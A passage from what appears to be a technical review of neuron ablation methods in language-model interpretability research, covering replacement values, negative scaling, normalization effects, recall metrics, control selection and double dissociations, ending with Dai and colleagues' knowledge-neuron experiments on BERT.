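Researchers often prefer means to zeros because means should keep the model closer to its normal state. The evidence for this is mixed. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, ablated a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, which normally predicts 60.1% of next tokens correctly. Accuracy fell to 49.7% with means, 48.0% with zeros, and 51.3% when they set each neuron to its most common value, a method they call peak ablation. Resampling, which used activations from random characters, random tokens or generated text, reduced accuracy to between 18% and 27%.

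Resampling does poorly because it can combine values that don't occur together, even though each is a value its neuron really takes. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. Suppose the natural states of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Taking the first neuron's value from (1, 0) and the second's from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. Changing one neuron on one prompt disturbs the model much less than resampling half the neurons, but it can still produce a state that no real text would.

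*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that, in image classifiers, replacing activations with zero did significantly less damage than replacing them with their mean. In reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that mean ablation gave more variable results than zero ablation.

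A mild replacement can also be uninformative. In preliminary tests for *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation lowered a benchmark score from about 60 to about 50 both for attention heads linked to reasoning and for a comparison set, so the scores did not distinguish the two groups.

These differences can be large enough to change a conclusion. Miller and colleagues retested a published circuit, a set of components in GPT-2 thought to carry out one task. The original test measured the circuit's performance at 87% of the full model's. Other methods that seemed reasonable gave figures above 100% or below 0%.

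Running the same comparison with several replacements is an easy precaution. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for the top 0.1% of neurons in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. When the replacement values came from matched prompts, ablating the neurons for language tasks lowered performance by 19.6 percentage points on those tasks and 0.4 on others. The researchers then repeated the analysis with means and with zeros.

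### What a negative multiple does

Let $w$ be the neuron's write vector, which appeared as $v_j$ in the earlier formulas. Replacing the activation $a$ with $v$ changes the residual stream by $(v-a)\,w$. When the replacement is a multiple of the activation, the change is

$$(\alpha a - a)\,w = (\alpha - 1)\,a\,w$$

| $\alpha$ | The neuron writes | Change from the normal run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a\,w$ | none |
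| 0 | nothing | $-a\,w$ |
| −1 | $-a\,w$ | $-2a\,w$ |
| −3 | $-3a\,w$ | $-4a\,w$ |

Scaling by −3 therefore changes the residual stream four times as much as zeroing does, in the same direction. Yona and colleagues varied $\alpha$ from 1 down to −3. In their best-known result, obtained at $\alpha = -3$, the model kept only 12.3% of its measured advantage on facts about Barack Obama.

A test of necessity has to remove the neuron's contribution, and among these multiples only $\alpha = 0$ does so. A negative multiple reverses the contribution's sign. In the earlier example, "Dublin" needs a total push of 10 and two neurons push 12 each, so recall survives the loss of either one. But scaling one by −3 gives 12 − 36 = −24, and recall fails. Even $\alpha = -0.2$ makes recall fail, because 12 − 2.4 = 9.6. A negative multiple can also make a minor contributor look necessary. If a neuron supplies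 1 unit of a total of 12, zeroing it leaves 11 and recall survives, while scaling it by −3 leaves 8 and recall fails.

Negative scaling does not fit Li and Janson's definition of total ablation either, since they require a replacement that does not depend on the prompt. Replacing the activation $a$ with $-3a$ keeps all the information that the neuron carried about the prompt, because dividing by $-3$ recovers $a$.

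Multiplying a neuron's activation by a negative number tests how recall responds to an opposing signal, so an effect at −3 should not be reported as evidence that recall needs the neuron. If zeroing the neuron changes nothing but reversing it erases the answer, later layers probably respond to that neuron's direction, and other neurons may supply enough of the same signal to make up for its loss. Someone who wants to suppress a model's recall of a person may care only that the reversal works.

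Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, give the clearest evidence that reversing a signal has a different effect from removing it. They studied the neurons whose readings deviate most from a bell curve. In a gated model, Swish turns a negative gate reading into a small negative number, never lower than about −0.28. Setting these small numbers to zero in 2% of each layer's neurons doubled perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Reversing their sign instead, again in 2% of neurons, raised perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277. One neuron will not do that much harm, but the gap between removal and reversal is already large at $\alpha = -1$.

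### Measuring the dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all of these replacements on one scale. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with a partner that differed only in the attribute it asserted, so that one was true and the other false. For a neuron that helps to distinguish them, the dose of a replacement $v$ is

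$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x)$$

Here $a(x)$ is the activation on the prompt under test, $a(x')$ is the activation on its partner, $m$ is their midpoint, and $\Delta$ is their difference. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint, and −1 sets it to the partner's activation. Doses between −1 and 1 therefore keep the activation between $a(x)$ and $a(x')$.

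With the usual methods, the researcher does not choose the dose. If a neuron's activation is 6 on a statement and 2 on its partner, then $m = 4$ and $\Delta = -4$, and zeroing gives a dose of −2. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average when the reference texts are balanced, but Ahmad and colleagues measured individual doses as large as 5.1, because dividing by a small $\Delta$ inflates the result. When resampling from a balanced mix of true and false statements, about half the draws come from the same class and change little, and the other half give a dose near −1.

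Ahmad and colleagues did not apply the scale to entity cells, but it is easy to work out what it gives there. Suppose the neuron's activation is $a$ when the prompt names its entity and 0 when the prompt names another one. Then $m = a/2$ and $\Delta = -a$. Substituting $v = \alpha a$ gives

$$\lambda = \frac{2(a/2 - \alpha a)}{-a} = 2\alpha - 1$$

If the neuron's activation is zero on prompts about other people, zeroing it gives a dose of −1, the same as swapping in its activation from one of those prompts. Scaling by −3 gives −7, which overshoots the swapped-in activation by three times the difference between the two natural activations. If the neuron's activation is 10 for its own entity and 2 for others, zeroing gives −1.5 and scaling by −3 gives −9. A gated neuron might reach large negative activations on some unrelated text, so the researcher should also check its lowest activation over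 a large sample.

Doses of this size are hard to interpret because the response is not proportional to the dose. Ahmad and colleagues found that the contributions of later components changed almost linearly with the dose between 1 and −1, but the response levelled off when they tested doses down to −7. Researchers therefore cannot estimate the damage at −1 by scaling down the damage at −7, and they can learn the effect of zeroing a neuron only by zeroing it.

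A large change to an activation can also affect the output through parts of the model that play no role in normal recall. Grant and colleagues call a departure from natural states harmless if later computation ignores it, and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways or changes behaviour that the researcher is not measuring. They mention earlier experiments that multiplied features by as much as 15. In the worst case, the intervention produces the predicted behaviour by a route that the model never uses. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds that there is no ground truth for real networks about which interventions succeed for the right reason. So if recall of Obama fails at $\alpha = -3$, the cause might be the loss of his identity or a disturbance that would disrupt the processing of any name.

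### Controls on which the neuron is silent

Intact recall about a control entity doesn't show that a negative multiple is harmless to other facts if the neuron is inactive on that entity. Researchers usually rely on such a control, reasoning that a generally destructive push would also damage recall about, for example, Donald Trump. But suppose the Obama neuron has an activation of 10 at "Obama" and 0 at "Trump". Scaling the activation by −3 changes the residual stream by $-40\,w$ at Obama's name and by $-4 \times 0 \times w = 0$ at Trump's. Recall about Trump would survive even if adding $-40\,w$ scrambled the representation of every person the model knows.

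*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) describes the same property for sparse autoencoder features in models that control robots. Multiplying an inactive feature leaves it at zero, so scaling can alter only concepts that are already active. Yona and colleagues likewise say that their scaling has its effect mainly at positions where the neuron would otherwise fire. An intact control therefore shows that the neuron fires selectively but gives no evidence that its output has a selective function.

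Zeroing also leaves silent neurons unchanged, but the inference is more reliable. If recall of the target fails when the neuron is set to zero, the model needed the neuron for the target. If the neuron was already silent for the control, the model did not need it there, though the activations alone show this without any ablation. With negative scaling, recall of the target might fail because of the size of the change in activation, and the control cannot rule that out because its activation did not change.

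A fair comparison would make the same change to the residual stream at both names. In the example, the researcher would subtract $40\,w$ at "Trump", which means setting the silent neuron's activation to −40 rather than the −30 it has at "Obama" after scaling. The researcher would also need to add vectors of the same length in other directions at both names.

| Same push at the control's name | Equal pushes in other directions at the target's name | Likely explanation |
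|---|---|---|
| Control survives | Target survives | The neuron's direction matters specifically for the target |
| Control fails | Target survives | The direction matters for many names, and only the firing is selective |
| Control fails | Target fails | Any push of this size disrupts recall |
| Control survives | Target fails | The target is unusually fragile |

Random directions are a rather weak comparison. The residual stream of Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.013. A random push may be harmless because later layers respond to hardly any of it. The write vectors of other neurons in the same layer, especially neurons selected for other people, would be a harder test because the model uses those directions.

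Yona and colleagues do not report an equal push at a control's name. Their closest test is the one for sufficiency, in which they replaced the name in a question with a placeholder and set one neuron's activation there. On questions the model could normally answer, the correct answer's first token was among the top five predictions 63.3% of the time with the matching neuron and 1.8% of the time with another entity's neuron. This is good evidence that the write vectors carry different content. But the test added a vector at a placeholder, and subtracting one at a real name could still do general harm.

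### The effect of a large push on layer normalization

Each block in these models rescales the residual stream before reading it. In the common version, RMSNorm, the model divides the vector $z$ by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, $g_i$:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(z)_i = \frac{z_i}{\sigma(z)}\, g_i, \qquad \sigma(z) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} z_i^2}$$

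Increasing one contribution therefore shrinks all the others. Suppose everything else in the stream has length 1, and the neuron normally adds a vector of length 0.5 at right angles to it.

| $\alpha$ | Neuron's contribution | Total length | Rest of the stream after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −1 | −0.5 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| −3 | −1.5 | 1.80 | 0.55 |

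At $\alpha = -3$, all other signals reach later layers at about 62% of their usual strength, and this general weakening could account for some of the lost recall. Zeroing has a mild opposite effect, strengthening the other signals by 12%. At $\alpha = -1$ the vector's length does not change, so reversing the sign without enlarging the activation avoids the problem. Because their reversal largely preserved the neurons' share of the normalization, Kong and colleagues could argue that their result came from the sign itself.

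A neuron that supplies a third of the stream's length would be exceptional, and for most neurons the effect is negligible. The risk is greatest in early layers, where the stream is usually shorter and where Yona and colleagues found nearly all of their entity cells. Ahmad and colleagues checked whether renormalization explained why later components appeared to compensate for an ablation, and found that it accounted for at most 4.5% of this apparent compensation. But they altered neurons in layers 18 to 33 and checked the final normalization at the answer's position, so their result may not apply to layer 2.

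Researchers can test for the effect directly by holding $\sigma$ at its value from the normal run. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) did this at the final normalization in *The Hydra Effect* when measuring how much each layer contributed to an answer. Doing the same at every normalization after the ablated neuron would show how much of the damage comes from rescaling.

### Which tokens to change

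A neuron has a separate activation at each token, so the researcher must also choose the tokens at which to intervene. Yona and colleagues scaled the neurons' activations at every token. Changing the activation only at the last token of the entity's name would more closely test the claim that the neuron gives access to the entity there. The same damage would support the claim, while less damage would mean that the neuron also had an effect at other tokens, perhaps at the end of the question, where the model produces the answer.

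The effect of ablating at every token depends on the replacement value. Zeroing or scaling the activation changes little where the neuron is inactive. Setting it to a fixed non-zero value, as mean ablation can, adds output at positions where the neuron normally contributes nothing. Resampling requires the two prompts to line up token by token, but "Ireland" and "New Zealand" may not have the same number of tokens. Miller and colleagues found that ablating at every position consistently gave a circuit a lower score than ablating only at the positions specified in its definition.

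### Training the model again after the ablation

All the tests so far leave the model's weights unchanged. Some researchers remove neurons and then continue training, which tests whether the model could learn the task without those neurons rather than whether it uses them.

In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) set selected neurons' weights to zero in small pretrained models, then trained the models to answer questions about who did what in a sentence. Removing neurons that responded to the person performing an action lowered the score on these questions by 2.9 points in the smallest model. In the largest, with 57 million parameters outside its embeddings, the score rose by 14.4 points, to 24.0%. Each figure comes from a single training run, though the shift from harm towards benefit also appeared in repeated runs on GPT-2 and Pythia models.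 The larger model may have relied on these neurons before the extra training and then found a better solution without them, so the rise does not mean that they were useless or harmful beforehand.

Further training can also make an ablation look more effective. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) studied an unwanted behaviour that a model had learned from training data that warned against it. Holding four features at zero while the model generated text left the behaviour's rate at 88%. Fine-tuning the model with those features held at zero reduced the rate to 0%. This might mean that the features mattered once the model could no longer compensate for their loss. But the fine-tuning also changed the weights, and may have removed the behaviour by itself.

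In tests of factual recall, the model can simply relearn the capital of Ireland if the extra training data contain it, so we can't infer anything about the original neuron from the model's recovery. Training only on facts about other countries would be more informative. If the model then answered "Dublin" again, the information must have survived the ablation somewhere else in the weights.

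## How loss of recall is measured and compared with controls

To measure the effect of an ablation, researchers compare the next-token probabilities of the intact and altered models on the same prompt. They have to choose how to turn the difference into a measure of lost recall and decide how large a loss would be unremarkable. Either choice can make a neuron look more selective than it is.

### Scoring the answer

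The simplest score for recall is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Researchers also use the logarithm of that probability, or check whether the correct answer is still the model's top choice. These three scores can rank the same ablations differently.

| Probability of the correct answer | Drop in probability | Drop in log-probability | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.49 | still correct |
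| 0.35 to 0.30, while a rival goes from 0.33 to 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.15 | becomes wrong |
| 0.0100 to 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 4.61 | wrong both times |

The first ablation caused the largest drop in probability, but only the second changed the model's answer. Its effect was small, but the correct answer had been only slightly more probable than another. The third caused by far the largest drop in log-probability, although the intact model already got that fact wrong. A few such facts can dominate an average of log-probabilities, so it makes sense to test only facts that the intact model gets right.

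Another score, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the whole distribution before the ablation, $P$, with the one after it, $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{y} P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

KL divergence can be computed without a correct answer, so it is useful for detecting side effects, but it doesn't distinguish a lost fact from a change of phrasing. Suppose ablation lowers the probability of "Dublin" from 0.8 to 0.1 and raises another token's from 0.1 to 0.8. The divergence is 1.46 nats whether the other token is "Belfast" or "the", but "Belfast" is a wrong answer, while "the" may be the start of "the city of Dublin".

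Letting the model write a full reply settles cases where the first token is ambiguous. The marketing company Dejan compared full replies while looking for where a Gemma 4 model stores its own name. The intact model gave its name. With the MLP block of layer 5 ablated, it replied in fluent English that it had no personal name. The first token alone would have shown only that the reply started differently. Full replies are slow to generate, though, and a person or program has to judge each one. They also don't reveal weakened recall if the words stay the same. Dejan ran the same comparison for each of the 6,144 neurons in that layer and lists this sweep among its failed methods.

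### What the first token misses

Most studies of factual recall score only the first token of the answer, because this takes only one run of the model. For each answer, Yona and colleagues looked up the probability of the first token of every accepted name and kept the highest. Their injection test counts a success when the right token is among the model's top five, which is lenient because a model that ranks the right token fifth will normally output something else.

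First tokens can also be ambiguous. "New York" and "New Delhi" both start with "New", so a model that would answer with the wrong city still gets full marks. The same can happen when an ablated model gets a person's first name right but not the surname. The score can also fall without any loss of knowledge, if the ablation makes the model start its answer with "the" or "It". Yona and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can understate the model's knowledge when answers have several tokens, and that it can reflect lexical priming, in which the prompt makes a word likely whether or not the model has recalled anything.

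Scoring the whole answer helps with shared beginnings. The researcher adds up the log-probability of each token given the ones before it:

$$\log p(\text{answer}) = \sum_{i} \log p(y_i \mid \text{prompt},\, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Scoring an answer by log-probability feeds the model the answer's correct earlier tokens, which are a hint. If the answer is the name of a president's wife, a model that is given "Mich" hardly needs to recall which president the question was about. Generated replies don't have this problem, so a reasonable compromise is to score every question by log-probability and generate full replies for a sample.

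### Retention against an unknown name

A raw drop in log-probability doesn't show how much knowledge is left. Even when a model has never heard of a person, it can often guess the nationality or profession from the question and the sound of the name. Yona and colleagues therefore measured recall from a baseline. They replaced the entity's name with a small set of unseen names and averaged the log-probabilities that the model then gave to the original answer. Their paper describes the resulting score in words, and the simplest formula that fits the description is

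$$R = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{unknown}}}{L_{\text{intact}} - L_{\text{unknown}}}$$

where each $L$ is the log-probability of the correct answer. Suppose that this is −0.5 in the intact model, −4.5 with unknown names, and −4.0 after the ablation. Then

$$R = \frac{-4.0 + 4.5}{-0.5 + 4.5} = \frac{0.5}{4.0} = 0.125$$

The model has kept an eighth of its advantage on the known entity. A retention of 1 means nothing was lost, and 0 means the model does no better than it would for an unknown entity. Retention falls below 0 if the ablation pushes the model away from the answer, which may well happen with negative scaling.

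Keeping an eighth of the advantage in log-probability means keeping much less than an eighth of the advantage in probability. In the example, the answer's probability falls from 0.607 to 0.018, compared with 0.011 for unknown names, so only 1.2% of the advantage in probability remains. Even at a retention of 0.5, the probability is down to 0.08. A curve of retention against ablation strength therefore makes the change in the model's answers look more gradual than it is.

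Retention depends heavily on which unknown names are used. If a different set of names had given −5.5 instead of −4.5, retention in the example would have been 0.30. With −3.5 it would have been −0.17. An invented name can also hint at the answer, as when an Irish name makes "Dublin" more likely as a birthplace. When a question is easy to guess, the formula divides by a small number, so small changes in score have a large effect. If the model gives the answer "American" −0.5 for the real person and −0.9 for strangers, an ablation that lowers the real person's score by 0.2 halves the retention. It would be better to leave such questions out and to repeat the calculation with several sets of names.

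### Why a well-known control can look spared

In the best-known case from the study of entity cells, recall about Barack Obama fell to a retention of 0.123 while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Comparing two entities like this assumes that equal disruption would produce equal scores. Often it wouldn't, because of how models turn scores into probabilities. With only two possible answers, the probability of the correct one depends on $d$, the difference between their scores (logits):

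$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

The curve is nearly flat when the model is almost certain and steep when it is unsure. The table shows the effect of an ablation that lowers $d$ by 2 for both a well-known control and a less well-known target. The last column assumes a probability of 0.05 with unknown names.

| | Change in $d$ | Probability before | Probability after | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
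| Control | −2 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Target | −2 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.49 |

The ablation reduced the logit difference equally for both facts, but the probabilities make the control seem unaffected and the target seem partly forgotten. Log probabilities have the same problem, because they also barely change with the logit difference when the probability is near 1. Comparing the logit differences directly shows the equal shift. When there are more than two possible answers, the researcher can use the log-odds of the correct answer, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, or the difference between its logit and that of one specified wrong answer.

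This ceiling effect is unlikely to explain the Obama result on its own. Under the same assumptions as in the table, it takes a push of about 3 logits to bring a target that starts at 0.60 down to a retention of 0.123. A control would have to start at about 99.94% to keep 0.996 of its advantage under that push. The model was seldom that confident on these questions. In the group that Yona and colleagues used for injection, a correct first token was among the model's top five predictions only 41.6% of the time, even with the real name in the question. The control more likely kept its advantage because the neuron is inactive at Trump's name. But a smaller gap, such as 0.5 against 0.9, could easily come from the ceiling effect.

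### Choosing the controls

The remedy is to match each target question with control questions that the model answers with similar confidence. Confidence isn't the only thing to match:

- Popularity, because a model has probably seen facts about famous entities in more forms and may have more ways to recall them.
- Type, because a neuron that serves all politicians will look specific to one if the controls are cities.
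- Relation, because a neuron that helps to recall spouses will look specific to Obama if the questions ask for his wife and for Trump's birthplace.

Trump matches Obama well in popularity and type, but he is only one control, and Yona and colleagues used two questions per entity for their causal checks. If an ablation damaged recall of entities at random, the target would do worse than a single control half the time. With 19 matched controls, it would do worse than all of them only one time in 20. Some controls should also be closely related to the target, because ablating a neuron for Obama might leave recall about Paris intact but damage recall about Joe Biden or Michelle Obama, which only questions about them would reveal.

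It is best to choose the controls before running the ablation. For Qwen3-8B, Yona and colleagues showed London and Paris because that pair separated more cleanly than Obama and Trump, which gave noisier results. They disclose this, but a pair picked for its clean separation illustrates the effect rather than testing it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, recommend showing where such an example lies in the distribution of all examples. For entity cells, that would mean plotting the target's and control's losses for all 200 entities and marking Obama among them.

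### Comparing with random neurons

Control entities show whether the damage is particular to the target. Whether it is particular to the neuron is a separate matter, and for that the researcher has to ablate other neurons. Li and Subramani did both, for sets of neurons rather than single ones. Their five models had 2 to 4 billion parameters, and the six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, working out which of two people receives an object, reading off an object's colour from a passage, and easy and hard science questions. For each task they ablated the set $S$ of neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples. They also ablated a random set $C$ of the same size, drawn from outside $S$, because losing any few thousand neurons may do some harm. Their measure of necessity is

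$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\mathrm{acc}(C) - \mathrm{acc}(S)}{\mathrm{acc}(\varnothing)}$$

where $\mathrm{acc}(\cdot)$ is the accuracy after ablating a set and $\varnothing$ means no ablation. If the intact model gets 80% of questions right, the random ablation leaves 74%, and ablating $S$ leaves 34%, the necessity is 40/80, or 0.5. The neuron sets averaged about that, 0.49 with integrated gradients as the selection method and 0.50 with RelP.

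Necessity doesn't show that a set belongs to one task, since a set that every task depends on would also score highly. So Li and Subramani defined a specificity gap. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the loss of accuracy on task $A$ after ablating the set found for task $B$, and let $n$ be the number of tasks:

$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

Every term is a loss on the same task, so differences in difficulty between tasks can't produce the gap. This avoids much of the ceiling problem. For neurons, the average gap was 29.4 percentage points with integrated gradients and 26.8 with RelP. For sets of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, it was only 0.7 and 5.4 points, so ablating another task's components did nearly as much harm as ablating the task's own. Replacing activations with means instead of zeros widened the gaps for neurons to 36.1 and 30.7 points.

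An ablation is specific here if it damages its own task more than other tasks, even if it damages those too. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating a task's own neurons reduced accuracy on the colour task and the two sets of science questions by between 55% and 72%, while ablating another task's neurons reduced it by between 26% and 31%. Each task's set averaged 2,242 neurons in that model, though, and ablating a single neuron should do far less damage to other tasks.

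The selected neurons were specific but varied between examples. The recurring set covered between 78% and 89% of a typical example's selection for attention heads and MLP blocks, compared with the 4% already mentioned for neurons. When Li and Subramani required a neuron to recur in 85% of examples, almost none qualified. None of the six tasks tests recall about a single entity, but the result is a reason to report the loss on each question separately. An average retention of 0.5 could mean that the model recalls every fact about Ireland less well, or that it has lost half of them and kept the rest.

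Two tasks didn't fit the pattern, and both show how the readout can limit a test. On Boolean logic, ablation had little effect in most cases. Gemma 2 2B was right only 51% of the time on these true-or-false problems before any ablation, so its accuracy had little room to fall, which is called a floor effect. On the task with two people, where every model scored 100%, ablating the recurring neurons left accuracy unchanged. Perfect accuracy can hide a weaker preference for the right name, so this alone doesn't show that the neurons had no effect. In a further test on Gemma 2 2B, ablating the 256 sparse autoencoder features that recurred across examples also left accuracy at 100%. But ablating the top features of each example lowered the correct name's log-probability by 12 to 20, which divides its probability by more than 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent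 the sentence template and that the features selecting the name vary from sentence to sentence.

A randomly chosen neuron is a rather weak control for ablating a single neuron, because most neurons are nearly inactive on any given prompt. A stricter control is a neuron in the same layer that is just as active at the entity's name and has a write vector of similar length, so that ablating it changes the residual stream by about as much. Testing a few hundred of these would show how unusual the candidate's effect is. The equal-sized pushes described for negative scaling serve the same purpose.

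### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists faced the problem of tasks that differ in difficulty long before anyone ablated a language model. If a patient with brain damage understands speech but struggles to produce it, this single dissociation suggests that the damaged area serves production in particular. But producing speech might be the harder task, and so the first to suffer from damage anywhere. If another patient, with damage elsewhere, speaks fluently but understands little, the two patients together form a double dissociation. Difficulty can't explain both cases, because production would have to be both harder and easier than comprehension.

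*A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) gives an example of a single dissociation in a network. The researchers trained a small network to repeat words, ablated its hidden units one at a time, and counted errors on real and invented words. Nearly all the ablations affected both kinds of word similarly, with slightly more errors on the invented ones. No ablation caused more errors on real words than on invented ones, so invented words may simply be easier to disrupt.

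For entity cells, a double dissociation would require ablating Obama's neuron and finding that recall about Obama fails while recall about Trump survives, then ablating Trump's neuron and finding the opposite. If recall about Trump survived the first ablation only because the model was so sure of the answers, it should also survive the second. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) defines an index of double dissociation for pairs of tasks. The index is positive only if each ablation harms its own task more than the other one, and it approaches 1 when both ablations are perfectly selective. That study ablates subspaces, which are sets of directions across many neurons, in small recurrent networks, but the index would work equally well for single neurons.

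A double dissociation doesn't prove that the model has a separate part for each entity. In Jonas and Kording's chip experiment, disabling some transistors stopped only Donkey Kong, and disabling others stopped only Space Invaders. This is a double dissociation, but all of those transistors belong to general-purpose circuits. The result shows only that the two games don't depend on exactly the same transistors.

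Double dissociations are easy to find by searching. Two hundred neurons, each matched to one entity, form 19,900 pairs. If the losses were pure noise, a given neuron would reduce recall of its own entity more than the other neuron did in half of the pairs, and both neurons would do so in a quarter. That makes nearly 5,000 apparent double dissociations. Requiring large losses would remove most of them, but a researcher who reports one striking pair should say how many pairs were available.

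### The full table

Testing every neuron against every entity avoids the need to choose pairs. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) takes a similar approach with larger units. It uses OLMoE, a model that splits the MLP in each of its 16 layers into 64 smaller networks called experts, with a router that picks 8 of them for each token. The researchers zeroed one expert at a time and measured the change in accuracy on every subtask of BLiMP, a test in which the model should prefer a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. This produced a table with a row for each expert and a column for each grammatical phenomenon.

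For factual recall, the rows would be the neurons and the columns the entities they were found for. With 200 of each and two questions per entity, the table takes 80,000 runs, far fewer than ablating every neuron in the model on a single prompt. Here is a small invented version, with the loss in log-odds:

| Neuron found for | Ireland | France | Japan | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
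| France | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Japan | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Kenya | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the neurons are selective, the large numbers should lie on the diagonal, which shows how much ablating each neuron harms recall for its own entity. The neurons for Ireland and France fit this pattern. Ablating the neuron for Japan gives 1.6 on the diagonal but does the same harm to every country, as happens with neurons whose ablation damages the model in general. Testing that neuron only on Japan would have made it look selective. Ablating the neuron for Kenya has no effect. A column of high numbers would suggest that the entity's facts fail under almost any ablation.

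The fairest comparison is within a column, because every entry in a column uses the same questions. For each entity, the researcher can check whether ablating its own neuron reduces recall more than ablating any of the others. If the losses were noise, this would happen for about one entity in 200. Related entities will complicate this check. Madrid and Atlético de Madrid share a top neuron, so their two rows would be identical. Unless the researcher groups the two, the neuron would count as unselective for at least one of them.

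The table also allows a stricter test, adapted from a proposal by Leavitt and Morcos. They argue that if selectivity matters, the damage from ablating a neuron should be proportional to how selective it is. Within a column, ablating neurons that respond more strongly to the entity's name should therefore do more damage. A smooth relationship over 200 neurons would be less likely to arise by chance than one large number on the diagonal. Yona and colleagues published a yes-or-no flag for whether each entity's neuron passed their checks, but the flag doesn't show how that neuron compares with the other 199.

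### Two answers from one run

Even a matched control uses a different prompt, so both the words and the model's internal state differ from the target's. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, avoid this by measuring the target and the control in the same run of a Sudoku model. They trained an eight-layer model on step-by-step solutions, with one token for each way of placing a digit in a cell. In the last MLP block, they found 91 neurons that each respond when one particular cell has only one possible digit left.

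They then collected 1,000 boards on which two cells were in this state at once, so the model had two correct next moves. For the cell the model was about to fill, they replaced the activation of its neuron (or of both neurons, for the few cells that have two) with the neuron's average activation. The logit for filling that cell fell by 11.4 on average, and the probability fell by 0.59. The logit of the other correct move rose by 0.66.

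This control is very clean because the two moves share the board, the token position, the run and the intervention. The ablation makes one change to the residual stream, and the researchers read both scores from the result. A control entity on which the neuron is inactive wouldn't guarantee the same intervention in both cases. Logits are the right measure here because probabilities must sum to 1, so the second move would have gained probability from the first one's loss even if nothing else had changed.

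The choice of control determines what the test can show. Each of these neurons raises all nine digits for its cell almost equally, and the correct digit already ranked first among them before the last MLP block in 98.8% of cases. If Kniazev and Fijalkow had used a wrong digit in the same cell as their control, ablation would presumably have lowered it about as much as the correct one. The neuron leads the model to fill that cell, and earlier layers determine the digit.

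A similar test for facts needs a prompt with two correct answers, such as a request to name the capital of either Ireland or France. After ablating the neuron for Ireland, the researcher would compare the logits of "Dublin" and "Paris". The result would be harder to interpret than in Sudoku because the model is larger and the neuron acts many layers before the answer, but differences in prompt wording could no longer explain it.

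### Checking for general damage

All these comparisons concern facts that somebody thought to test. To look for wider harm, researchers usually measure perplexity on ordinary text, such as news or encyclopedia articles:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})\right)$$

Because perplexity averages over all $N$ tokens, it detects mild, widespread damage well but can miss severe damage to something rare. For example, if a neuron is active on one token in 10,000 and ablating it lowers the log-probability of the correct token by 5 each time, the average log-probability falls by 0.0005 and a perplexity of 8 rises to 8.004. That change is too small to notice, even though the model now fails wherever the neuron matters. It is more revealing to search a large body of text for the passages that activate the neuron most and measure the damage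 there. If some of those passages are about other people, those people belong in the table of controls.

Testing the model on a sample of unrelated facts shows whether the ablation damages recall more generally. The sample should cover many relations and include facts that the model only just gets right, since it will lose these first. Almost any change to the model will make it get some of them wrong, so the researcher should compare the number lost with the number lost after ablating randomly chosen neurons with similar activity.

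Fluency needs a separate check because a model that produces gibberish also fails to name the capital of Ireland. Yona and colleagues checked that the model had not collapsed before they accepted a neuron. One method that takes little compute is to have the intact model score the perplexity of text written by the ablated model, although endless repetition also gets a low perplexity and needs its own test. Wrong answers can also help show what the model has lost. A model that gives "Belfast" or "Edinburgh" as Ireland's capital has kept the relation but lost the country, while one that answers with a stray comma probably has broader damage.

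## Removing the neurons tied to one fact or relation

The term "knowledge neuron" comes from Dai and colleagues' experiments on BERT. BERT is now mostly of historical interest, but later researchers studying facts and neurons still use or dispute the group's method.

### The original experiments on BERT

Dai and colleagues set the activations of a fact's knowledge neurons, about four per fact, to zero. This lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, compared with 1.5% for neurons picked by activation. Doubling the activations raised the probability by 31.17% for the knowledge neurons and lowered it by 1.27% for the others. These changes are relative, so a 29% drop would take a probability of 0.60 to about 0.43, and the correct answer might well still be the model's first choice.

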